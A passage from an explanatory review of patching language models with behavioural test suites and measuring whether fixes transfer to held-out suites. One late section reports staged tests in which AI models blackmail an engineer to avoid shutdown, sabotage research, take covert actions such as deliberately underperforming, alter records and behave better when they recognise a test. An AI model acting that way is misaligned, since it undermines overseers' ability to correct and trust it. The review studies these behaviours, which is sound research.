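|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 72.9 | 61% |
| Patched, new cases of trained functionalities | 90.3 | 100% |
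| Patched, left-out functionalities | 86.6 | 91% |
| Patched, left-out classes | 81.0 | 80% |
| Patched, left-out test types | 66.0 | 55% |

The calculation assumes that the same film-review accuracy went into all of the patch's G scores. The paper shows its pass rates only as colours in a heat map, so the calculated rates can't be checked against printed numbers. One reassuring sign is that the calculated pass rate for trained functionalities is 99.99%, and it would have been above 100% if the accuracy in the formula had been even half a point too low.

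### Results on the three tasks

The next table gives the recovered pass rates for all three tasks with plain fine-tuning. The original-task score is accuracy, except in reading comprehension, where it is the share of answers that exactly match the reference. For the unpatched models, all four columns are compared with the same pass rate.

| Task and schedule | Original task | Trained functionalities | Left-out functionalities | Left-out classes | Left-out test types |
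|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, original only | 91.7 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Original, then suite | 82.3 | 100 | 91 | 80 | 55 |
| Mixed | 91.3 | 97 | 91 | 71 | 59 |
| Original, then mixed | 90.8 | 97 | 89 | 72 | 60 |
| Duplicate questions, original only | 91.3 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Original, then suite | 89.4 | 98 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Mixed | 91.9 | 96 | 68 | 60 | 64 |
| Original, then mixed | 91.8 | 97 | 70 | 65 | 64 |
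| Reading, original only | 84.6 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Original, then suite | 3.8 | about 90 | about 45 | about 34 | about 24 |
| Mixed | 85.5 | 98 | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| Original, then mixed | 83.4 | 97 | 58 | 51 | 51 |

Every patch passes at least 90% of new cases from the trained functionalities, so a developer who tested only those would think all three tasks were fixed. On classes left out of training, the sentiment patches still gain 10 to 19 points, the duplicate-question patches change by no more than about three points, and the reading patches get worse.

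Sentiment may do better because fine-tuning on nearly any part of the suite teaches the model that neutral is a possible answer, which would help in every part that has neutral cases. The original film reviews are all positive or negative. BELUGA counts an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" is between one third and two thirds, and a model that usually gives its answer a probability of 97% will rarely fall in that range. Luz de Araujo and Roth don't separate the effect of learning to answer "neutral" from that of a better grasp of language, such as negation.

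On left-out classes in sentiment, the usual patch and the mixed schedule have almost the same G (81.0 and 80.1), but the usual patch passes 80% of the cases and the mixed schedule only 71%. Mixing in film reviews reduced transfer but left film-review accuracy nine points higher, a trade most developers would probably accept.

### When a close relative makes things worse

Leaving one functionality out of fine-tuning can be at least as hard for the model as leaving out its whole class. The duplicate-question suite has two functionalities whose cases come from nearly identical templates but have opposite labels. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, while "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not.

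A model trained on only one of these two functionalities can learn that swapped names always mean the same answer, and it then fails the other completely. A model trained on neither does better because it never learns that rule. A very low score on a left-out functionality may therefore come from training on a related one that taught the model the wrong rule, and the remedy is to train on both.

Training on related kinds of failure can also help. In the reading suite, most patches improved performance on questions about possessive pronouns when their training data included personal pronouns and the words "former" and "latter", which belong to the same class. Improvements were much rarer when the training data left out the whole class.

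### How a model passed the suite and forgot how to read

The usual patch lowered exact match in reading comprehension from 84.6% to 3.8%, while the model still passed about 90% of the suite. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that on SQuAD, the original reading dataset, models that had collapsed like this often answered with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all.

A model could pass the suite while giving useless answers to SQuAD questions, because the labeled tests and invariance tests use different kinds of passage. The labeled tests use short template passages such as "Maria is an intern. Austin is an editor." The invariance tests use real SQuAD passages with small changes, such as a typo in the question, and require only that the answer stay the same. A model that always answers with a full stop passes the typo test. The patched models had in effect learned to distinguish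 the two kinds of passage, answering the template questions properly and giving useless but consistent answers to everything that looked like SQuAD.

The sentiment model did something similar when minimum functionality tests were left out, which left it no training cases with right answers. It then classified 95% of film reviews as negative, although only 47% are. On the labeled suite cases, it classified only 0.3% as negative, although 43% are. This is why the sentiment model appears to transfer so poorly to left-out test types. The duplicate-question model did not have this problem because its directional tests have right answers.

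Mixing in the original data removes the loophole, because the model now has to answer questions about SQuAD passages correctly. Exact match returned to 85.5% with the mixed schedule and 83.4% with the original-then-mixed schedule. But the patch still didn't generalize to left-out classes, where the pass rate was 51% to 52%, below the unpatched model's 56%.

### What regularisation added

Luz de Araujo and Roth also tried seven methods meant to stop a model from learning its training data too narrowly. The two standard ones are a stronger penalty on large parameters and more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Two others begin by training only the model's final layer, and one of them stops there. The last three (IRM, Group-DRO and Fish) treat each functionality as a separate environment and favour rules that work in all of them. Fish, for instance, favours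 parameter changes that help several environments at once.

Eight methods, including plain fine-tuning, and three patching schedules give 24 combinations per task. The table shows how many of these had a significantly higher G than the unpatched model.

| Task | Better on left-out functionalities | Better on left-out classes | Largest gain in G on left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 22 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 12.8 points |
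| Duplicate questions | Not stated | 7 of 24 | 2.2 points |
| Reading | A third | None | 0.5 points, not significant |

The original-then-mixed schedule with extra dropout had the highest average G over all tasks and tests, at 79.2. Plain fine-tuning on the same schedule had 78.8, and the unpatched models had 71.7, so the schedule mattered far more than the method. Extra dropout helped on left-out sentiment classes, where the pass rate works out to 81%, compared with 72% without it, but it made no difference on left-out reading classes.

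Fish was most useful when training used only the suite, with no original data mixed in. There it kept exact match in reading at 84.0%. However, the three environment methods did badly on the mixed schedule, probably because the original data counted as only one of up to 54 environments. With IRM, accuracy on film reviews fell to 57.1%.

Luz de Araujo and Roth did not tune each method's own settings, so some methods might do better with tuning. Picking the best of 24 results also overstates how well any one method would do on a new task. They advise against training on behavioural tests with the methods they had.

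### Writing the rules into the prompt

A language model that follows instructions can receive the suite's expectations as text instead of training cases. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) wrote these expectations as 144 rules for the three CheckList suites and HateCheck, for example "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer". They put all the rules for a task into the prompt without changing the model's parameters. To test transfer, they removed either the one rule that applied to the case being tested or every rule in its class.

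The seven models ranged in size from one with 80 million parameters to the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. In prompts that also had four solved examples, rules lowered the average score of the three smallest models and raised that of the four largest by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The table gives ChatGPT's G scores for that kind of prompt. HateCheck appears twice because the study paired it with each of the two tweet collections.

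| Task | No rules | All rules | Without the rule that applies | Without its whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.3 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| Duplicate questions | 77.3 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| Reading | 64.2 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Hate speech, smaller collection | 28.4 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Hate speech, larger collection | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 38.0 |

Removing the relevant rule from the prompt lowers performance by at most about two points. With the usual BELUGA patch for duplicate questions, leaving out the relevant functionality lowered it by 13 points. Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that overfitting to the listed functionalities is much less of a concern with prompts than with fine-tuning.

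That seems right, but it isn't quite transfer. The gap may be small because the relevant rule had little effect. Across functionalities, gains with the relevant rule correlated closely with gains without it, so the list as a whole evidently mattered more than any single rule.

The functionalities that improved most depended on how the task defines its answers, such as when to call a sentence neutral. Those that declined most needed linguistic skill, such as understanding negation or working out whom a pronoun refers to. A written rule can define a duplicate question for a model, but apparently it couldn't improve how well these models understood negation.

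Asking the models to explain which rule applied before answering usually lowered their scores. ChatGPT's average fell from 60.9 to 50.9, partly because some explanations hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The models date from 2023, so the small gains are probably a poor guide to what a list of rules would do today. Removing one rule at a time is still an easy way to test that.

### Leave-one-out tests on larger models

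Fine-tuning can transfer further in larger models. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to ignore hints towards a particular answer. They first had the model reason through a question without a hint, then added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer and trained the model to produce its earlier reasoning anyway.

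This is invariance training with a fixed target. BELUGA's loss compares two predictions that can both change during training, so a model can end up giving the same useless answer to everything. Chua and colleagues prevented this by using a target text from before training. They also used ordinary instructions for half of the training data.

The researchers trained a model on one kind of bias, then tested it on that and eight others, using questions from datasets that weren't in the training. For some of these biases, the table shows how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt was biased toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had the same amount of extra training, but on prompts without biasing hints.

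| Bias | Before | Control | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Solved example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

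Biased reasoning fell by an average of 37% on untrained biases, compared with 86% on the trained one. Some of that 37% would have happened with any further training, and the reduction relative to the control was about 29%. The reduction also varied between biases, and bias from the order of options barely fell. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no extra text for the model to learn to ignore.

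Varying the wording of the user's suggestion made a large difference. The main experiment used 64 paraphrases. With a single wording, the reduction on biases left out of training was only 20%.

Two studies trained models to obey checkable instructions, such as a word limit. In *VerIF* (2025), reinforcement learning on five types of instruction also improved performance on most other types, though by less than on those five. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 54 kinds of instruction, 25 of them from a benchmark called IFEval. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its score on 58 kinds it had never trained on rose from 25.5 to 44.6. The training did transfer, although the researchers had designed many of the training instructions to practise the same underlying skills, such as counting and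 copying.

The same training lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores fell by about one point on school mathematics and about two on general knowledge. Pyatkin and colleagues observed that models trained this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the task, so a recipe may meet its word limit but be worse as a result.

They also left out one category of IFEval instructions at a time. Leaving out length limits or keywords hurt the overall score most, while leaving out formatting or upper and lower case hardly mattered. The model already followed 94% of the formatting instructions before any of this training, compared with 69% of the length limits, so it had little left to learn about formatting, and the result doesn't show that it learned formatting from the other categories. The reported score also covers the whole benchmark, most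 of which the model had still trained on. Measuring transfer would require the score on the left-out category alone, before and after training.

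## Testing the patched model on suites built by others

A developer who holds out part of a suite for testing still trains and tests on examples written by the same people, who may use similar wording and the same idea of a right answer throughout. A suite built by another group is less likely to share these patterns, so it is a harder test of whether the patch taught the intended ability.

### What makes a second suite independent

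Testing on texts by different writers matters even when nobody uses templates. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained hate speech detectors on texts that a small team had written by hand. In the second round, their model did well when all the writers had contributed to both the training and the test data, but performance dropped substantially when the researchers held out all the texts by some writers for testing. In the final dataset, about half of each test set comes from people who wrote none of the training texts.

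A shared generator can leave the same clue in the training and test data, even if someone else checks the labels. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, generated pairs of questions about photos, such as "Is there exactly one toilet in the image?" and "Are there exactly six toilets in the image?" Only questions about a count of one are singular. A rule that answers "yes" to singular questions and "no" to plural ones gets 91.3% of the counting pairs right on a human-labeled test without using the photos.

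Two suites can also assign different labels to the same example. HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), has two labels, for whether the second sentence follows from the first or not. Ordinary inference data has three, because it separates contradictions from neutral pairs. In the pair "The actor was helped by the judge" and "The actor helped the judge", the second sentence may or may not be true, so "neutral" seems right, but many readers would take the first sentence to mean that the actor didn't help the judge. McCoy and colleagues avoided the problem by counting both neutral pairs and contradictions as "does not follow".

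Such a merger isn't always possible, because suites can define hate speech differently. Vidgen and colleagues don't count attacks on men, white people or heterosexuals. The United Nations' definition covers attacks on people because of their race or gender, without naming particular groups, so a suite that applied it literally would label some of those attacks as hate speech. If two sets of rules disagree on 10% of a suite's cases, a model that follows the first set perfectly can score at most 90% under the second. A developer can estimate this ceiling by labeling a sample of the second suite under the first suite's rules.

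### HANS cases and another group's comparisons

HANS tests whether a model relies on superficial rules, such as assuming that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. BERT, trained on ordinary inference data, was right at least 95% of the time when these rules gave the right answer, but only 4% to 16% of the time when they gave the wrong one.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT on its 392,702 original examples plus 30,000 new ones from the same 30 templates as HANS. Its accuracy rose to 100% in every part of HANS and went from 84.1% to 84.4% on ordinary inference.

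BERT could have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 kinds of case. The table gives BERT's accuracy on some of the left-out kinds.

| Left-out kind of case | Does the second sentence follow? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | No | 0% | 100% |
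| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | No | 8% | 84% |
| "Unless the senators ran, …" / "The senators ran" | No | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, …" / "The banker ran" | Yes | 100% | 3% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | No | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Yes | 100% | 0% |

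The same training run left out both the "unless" and "because" sentences, and the model answered "does not follow" to nearly all of them. That answer is correct for "unless" but not for "because", so the "unless" result doesn't show a complete fix. The two passive cases, which have opposite answers, were left out in separate runs. Each run trained on one case and left out the other, and the model apparently learned to give the trained case's answer to every passive sentence.

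McCoy and colleagues tested the model on sentence pairs that Dasgupta and colleagues had published in 2018. The second sentence in each pair swaps the two things being compared, as in "The cat is not more nasty than the dog" and "The dog is not more nasty than the cat". HANS has no comparisons and uses a different vocabulary. On pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. On pairs where it does follow, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the model hadn't simply started to answer "does not follow" more often.

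The short comparisons are good evidence of transfer to another suite. They differ from HANS in subject and wording, but the same rule about shared words gives the wrong answer on both. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the long comparisons improved less because most HANS sentences are short. If so, the model learned when not to apply the rule only for sentences about as long as those it trained on.

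### Hate speech detectors and HateCheck

Vidgen and colleagues started with RoBERTa, trained on 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets. In each of four rounds, trained annotators wrote about 10,000 texts to try to fool the current model, and the researchers then trained a new model with these texts added. From the second round on, half of the texts were small edits of other texts that reversed the label, such as changing the target of an insult from a group of people to the local council.

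The model that the annotators faced in the first round, trained only on the existing datasets, got 60% of HateCheck right. The model they faced in the fourth round, trained on three rounds of their texts, got 95% right. The best of the four models tested in the HateCheck paper scored 77%.

After the first round alone, the model correctly identified 91% of HateCheck's hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share of harmless texts than before. Its overall accuracy still rose by some 24 points, to about 84%, because 69% of the suite is hateful. The decline on harmless texts is probably partly because about 65% of the first-round texts were hateful and none had an edited counterpart with the opposite label. The fourth-round model, which had also trained on such counterparts, got 95% of hateful and 93% of harmless texts right.

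Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck may not be independent of their data. In the second round, they gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and these resemble the ones HateCheck tests. Two of the researchers, Vidgen and Waseem, also helped to write HateCheck. Only 21 texts matched HateCheck cases after the researchers removed capitals and punctuation, which is at most 0.6% of the suite, so the problem isn't copying. But the annotators knew what kinds of text to write, and another team might not have.

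The study also did not test on ordinary posts like those in the 11 original datasets. When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained on HateCheck itself, accuracy on ordinary tweets fell. Nobody can tell from HateCheck scores whether the same happened here.

In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran three more rounds, this time on hate speech that uses emoji. They started with a DeBERTa model trained on all the earlier data. They also wrote HatemojiCheck, a suite of 3,930 cases. The table gives accuracy in percent.

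| Model | HatemojiCheck | HateCheck | Test texts from emoji rounds | Test texts from earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the emoji rounds | 77.9 | 95.6 | 58.5 | 82.8 |
| After the first | 87.9 | 96.1 | 75.7 | 82.3 |
| After the second | 86.7 | 95.5 | 75.9 | 82.4 |
| After the third | 87.1 | 96.6 | 74.4 | 82.7 |

HateCheck contains no emoji tests, and the model already passed almost all of its tests. The stable HateCheck scores therefore suggest that the emoji training did little damage, but they don't show that it transferred. The ten-point gain on HatemojiCheck came after one round of about 2,000 texts, and further rounds added nothing.

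HatemojiCheck is only partly independent of the training data. The lead researcher wrote its cases and a separate team of annotators wrote the training texts, but the same researchers planned both and used the same definition of hate. The annotators also came up with some of the same tricks that the suite uses, such as replacing a group's name with an emoji.

HatemojiCheck includes harmless sentences like "My new manager is a woman", which become hateful when a disgusted emoji follows. Kirk and colleagues' model still classified fewer than half of the versions without the emoji correctly after the first two rounds (45% and 43%). This result shows a gap in the new training data. Every new text had to contain at least one emoji, so none was a harmless sentence about a group without emoji.

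### A vision-language model trained on its own failures

Qi and Wang ran a more recent and much more detailed test. They patched Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, using failures on questions they had generated automatically.

Each case was a pair of yes/no questions about one photo that differed in one way and had opposite answers. The questions covered whether an object is present, its colour, its position relative to another object, the number of objects, and negated statements. The answers came from existing descriptions of the photos. The model had to get both questions right to pass. In the larger of two batches, which had 2.5 million pairs, it failed 22.2% of all pairs and 53.7% of those about position.

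When one of the researchers checked a sample of 100 of these failures, only 45 were clear model errors, while 37 had wrong labels and 18 were ambiguous. Qi and Wang therefore asked three other AI models to answer the questions without seeing the labels, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both labels. This removed two thirds of the failures, including about a third of the clear model errors in the audited sample.

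They used LoRA to train the model on 12,000 of the remaining pairs, with answers that also gave the fact, such as "No, there is one toilet, not six." They added an equal number of general examples, most with the original model's own answers, to preserve the model's other abilities.

On 1,500 held-out failures about other photos, the pass rate rose from 10.0% to 82.8%. The unpatched model passed a few because the instructions before each question differed slightly from those used to collect the failures. Qi and Wang also built a fairer test of 747 pairs, which they drew whether or not the model had failed them. One of the researchers labeled these pairs without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. Overall accuracy on this test rose from 87.4% to 92.4%, but results varied greatly across the five kinds of question.

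| Kind of question | Held-out failures repaired | Fairer test, before | Fairer test, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 93.0% | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| Number | 90.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Negation | 88.9% | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Presence | 76.3% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Colour | 66.1% | 88.0% | 90.3% |

The patch made the model worse at negation, although it seems to have fixed the problem if one looks only at held-out failures. The loss comes entirely from negated statements about objects that aren't in the photo, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. Only 6.1% of the negations in training were of this kind, compared with half of those in the fairer test. Held-out failures can't reveal much of this damage because they include only cases that the model failed before the patch.

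#### The controls

Qi and Wang tested several other explanations for the repair. To test the simplest, they used a classifier that saw the questions but not the photos. It passed 73.2% of the held-out failures, because the failures had patterns in their wording. When the researchers replaced every photo with a black image, the patched model passed 47.5%, compared with 1.9% for the unpatched model.

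They also changed the training data. In the table, "general examples" are meant to preserve old abilities, and VisMin is another group's public dataset that also uses small differences between images or captions.

| Training data | Held-out failures repaired | Fairer test | Negations about absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Checked failures and general examples | 82.8% | 92.4% | 65.9% |
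| Unchecked failures and general examples | 76.0% | 80.8% | 4.0% |
| Random checked pairs and general examples | 73.4% | 92.0% | – |
| VisMin and general examples | 27.0% | 84.5% | 82.2% |
| General examples alone | 9.9% | 85.3% | 78.7% |
| Question text only, no photos | 73.2% | 67.3% | 6.7% |

Fine-tuning on unchecked failures repaired the model almost as much as fine-tuning on checked ones, but left it worse than before on the fairer test. The model had learned to answer negated questions from their wording. This problem did not show up on the benchmarks that Qi and Wang had used while designing their method, where the model scored within 0.7 points of the one trained on checked failures.

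Training on failures instead of random pairs raised the repair rate by about nine points but made almost no difference on the fairer test. This agrees with the randomised experiment on adversarial questions, where a random sample of the writers' questions worked at least as well as the ones that fooled the model. However, the random pairs included almost no negated statements about the position of absent objects, and accuracy on those statements fell from 72.0% to 16.0%. The results for random pairs and for general examples alone come from one training run each.

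The improvement on position is harder to dismiss. Most of it came from questions about "above" and "below", where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 95.6%. The improvement also held when the wording suggested the wrong answer, so the model must have used the photos. On paraphrased questions, the patched model scored 87.3% and the unpatched model scored 62.0%.

#### Scores on outside benchmarks

The fairer test still came from Qi and Wang's own generator, but they also tested the patched model on four outside benchmarks. They chose these benchmarks and decided how to score them before evaluating any patched model on them. The patched model gained 2.9 points on the part of CV-Bench about flat images and lost 3.3 points on BLINK, a test of visual perception. Scores on MME, MMVP and the other part of CV-Bench didn't clearly change. Part of the CV-Bench gain was in counting, which also improved after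 training on the general examples alone, so the gain isn't clear evidence that the repair to the model's handling of position carried over.

What'sUp is a set of controlled photos showing pairs of objects in different positions. The patched model picked the right caption out of four 97.7% of the time, about the same as before the patch. But Qi and Wang also turned the photos into pairs of yes/no questions like the ones in training. For photos of one object under another, the share with both answers right fell from 84.5% before the patch to 26.4% after. The model correctly said "yes" to "under" but usually said "yes" to "on" as well.

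The training questions had used "above" and "below". When the captions used those words, the patched model got 99.6% of the same photos right, but it then did much worse on photos of one object on top of another. Unfamiliar words can't be the whole explanation, because a version trained without any of the position pairs also confused "on" and "under". The patched model could still detect where the objects were, since it chose the right caption for every "under" photo.

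The patched model also got worse at questions about two images at once. On one test, the model had to pick which of two images matched a caption, and then do the same for the opposite caption. Its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 49.6%. Training on the general examples alone lowered it to 48.4%, so the loss occurs even without training on the failures. The unpatched model had described both images before choosing, while the patched one just answered "First" or "Second". Asking the patched model to describe the images first recovered 10.7 points on average.

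Much of this should carry over to text-only models. Text suites also have wrong labels that are concentrated among the failures, and templates whose wording reveals the answer. The text equivalent of the black-image test is the control model that saw only the answer choices. Training on short answers could also stop a text model from working through a problem before answering. The mistakes with "under" and with pairs of images may be specific to this model.

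### Training on the right action or on the reasons for it

Anthropic had a similar problem with behaviour rather than classification. Its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in staged tests. In the best-known test, the model works as an agent at a fictional company, receives information that an engineer is about to shut it down, and can blackmail the engineer over an affair.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of situations similar to those in the tests, in which the model has a goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Across three staged tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the average rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%.

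The next version used the same kind of situation but different responses. The researchers generated the transcripts with instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about ethics, then removed those instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant explained why it wouldn't act badly, whereas in the first set it had often just ignored the opportunity. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of 85 million tokens (a token is usually a word or part of one).

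Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on data much less similar to the tests, transcripts in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant uses no tools and has no dilemma of its own. Training on 3 million tokens of this data lowered the rate about as far as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like situations.

The two patches differed on a separate audit, in which an automated system looks for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on test-like situations didn't reduce misbehaviour on held-out parts of this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the models compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, also almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence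 because the models differ in many other ways.

In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no patch, so the content of the responses mattered far more than having a user ask for advice.

In another experiment, the researchers took a base model, before any training as an assistant, and trained it on documents discussing the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, followed by ordinary chat examples. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. Few of the stories involved anything like blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

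Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on documents about a set of principles can change what it learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values when the earlier documents covered different principles.

These tests are not fully independent, because Anthropic designed both the training and the audits. Anthropic also generated the advice data from a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. So the advice differed from the tests in form, but its authors knew what the tests were about. In later simulated deployments, Anthropic still found frontier models doing things like altering records and hiding a code change.

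The results still suggest that explanations transfer better than examples of the right action, at least for this kind of behaviour. But training on test-like situations didn't improve results on the held-out parts of the audit, so transfer does not seem easy.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations that it takes to be real and never in situations that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of the test situations, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 18%. If a patch only raises the share of tests it recognises to 60%, the measured rate falls to 8%, but the model behaves no differently in real use.

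The problem affects even the broadest case of transfer. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a written set of principles before acting, to prevent covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

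However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement, so 0.4% may be too low an estimate for real use. The result is still encouraging because the training reduced covert actions in many unfamiliar situations.

More test suites don't necessarily solve this, because a model can recognise tests by different authors if they all look artificial. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it couldn't have been in their pretraining data, but a model could still recognise that a situation looks staged. Training on thousands of staged dilemmas may even make a model better at recognising them, which is one possible reason why that patch helped so much on similar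 tests and so little elsewhere.

A developer can compare how often the model misbehaves in runs where it mentions a test and in runs where it doesn't. This isn't conclusive, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Test cases taken from real use, with private details removed, are harder for a model to tell apart from ordinary requests.

A model can recognize a test suite without anything like awareness. The reading comprehension model that Luz de Araujo and Roth patched passed most of the suite after learning only to distinguish template passages from ordinary ones.

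### What transfer depended on

The table compares what the training data and the second test had in common. The results are accuracy, except in the last two rows.

| Second test | In common with the training data | Missing from the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short comparisons, after HANS cases | Same misleading rule, short sentences | Comparisons | 28% to 73% |
| Long comparisons, after HANS cases | Same misleading rule | Comparisons, long sentences | 26% to 33% |
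| HateCheck, after three rounds | Known weaknesses, some of the same researchers | HateCheck's templates | 60% to 95% |
| Paraphrased questions about position | Same kinds of photo and relation | The new wording | 62.0% to 87.3% |
| Negations about absent objects | Same templates | All but a few such cases | 88.0% to 65.9% |
| Choosing between two images | Photos | Questions about two images | 74.3% to 49.6% |
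| Anthropic's audit, after test-like dilemmas | The aim of avoiding harmful actions | Most of the audit's situations | No reduction in misbehaviour |
| Staged dilemmas, after advice to users | The ethical principles | Dilemmas of the model's own | Harmful actions from 22% to about 1% |

New wording alone didn't prevent transfer: the successful patches used different training sentences from those in the second test, but the right answer depended on the same distinction in both. In several of the failures, the training data covered only one side of a distinction. BERT's passive training sentences all had the same answer, and the patched model gave that answer to every passive sentence. Qwen3-VL's training negations were almost all about objects that were present, and the emoji data had no harmless sentences without emoji.

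In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, models trained on questions that had fooled a model did better on DROP than models trained on ordinary questions. The pattern may also explain this result, since DROP's questions were also written to beat a model.

This comparison was made after the fact, across studies with different models and methods, so it can't establish which shared feature mattered. The suites with the largest gains tended to have the closest links to the training data. A direct test would keep the patch fixed and vary one link at a time. For example, one new group could write cases for the same functionality under the same labelling rules, and another could then write them under its own rules.

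Before running a second suite, a developer can look for training cases that require the same distinction as each functionality in that suite, and check that they include both possible answers. If they include only one, a high score on test cases with that answer is no evidence of a fix.

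## Patching in rounds

The examples in a first patch often cover only one side of a distinction, and the patched model may then make the opposite mistake. A developer can test the model again, add the cases it now gets wrong to the training data with correct labels, and fine-tune once more. But each round takes time and more labeled data, and each new patch can undo an earlier one.

### How one bug replaces another

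*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes a sentiment model that rated neutral sentences about immigration as negative, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". After fine-tuning on correctly labeled sentences like this, the model often answered "neutral" even for strongly negative sentences about immigration, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban". The fine-tuning data had no negative sentences about immigration, so a model could fit it by rating every sentence about immigration as neutral. A second round of fine-tuning that included negative sentences corrected both kinds of error.

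A model for detecting duplicate questions went wrong in a similar way. It had to learn that "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" ask the same thing. After one round, it also treated "more patient" and "more irritable" as equivalent, and even "more British" and "less American". The CheckList suite already included pairs with "less" before "more" to catch a shortcut based on word order, but none of its tests exactly covers these two unforeseen mistakes.

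### AdaTest's two loops

Ribeiro and Lundberg built AdaTest to find such mistakes quickly. Its testing loop has five steps:

1. The user enters a few tests on one topic. The model may pass all of them.
2. The tool puts seven tests into a prompt for GPT-3, favouring varied ones that the model fails or nearly fails. GPT-3 usually writes between 25 and 150 similar tests.
3. The tool runs the model on the new tests and sorts them by how badly it fails.
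4. The user reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and groups them into subtopics.
5. The kept tests go into the next prompt, and the loop starts again.

Because the prompts favour near-failures, the search moves towards inputs that the model gets wrong. One user began with "This is not good", which the model gave a 0% probability of being positive. The probability was 28% for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and 94% for a later suggestion, "I didn't think the eggs were very good". In a study, ten people who knew machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

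In the debugging loop, the user fine-tunes the model on the collected tests, mixed with an equal amount of original training data. The user then runs the testing loop on the patched model, adds any new failures and fine-tunes again.

### AdaTest data against template data

To compare AdaTest's data with CheckList's, Ribeiro and Lundberg patched two RoBERTa-Large models, one for duplicate questions and one for sentiment. For each task, they chose six topics (CheckList functionalities) with high failure rates. The template patches used 50 CheckList cases per topic. The AdaTest patches started from five cases per topic and grew until new failures became hard to find. On average, this took 2.8 rounds and produced 42 cases per topic for duplicate questions, and took 3.8 rounds and produced 56 cases per topic for sentiment.

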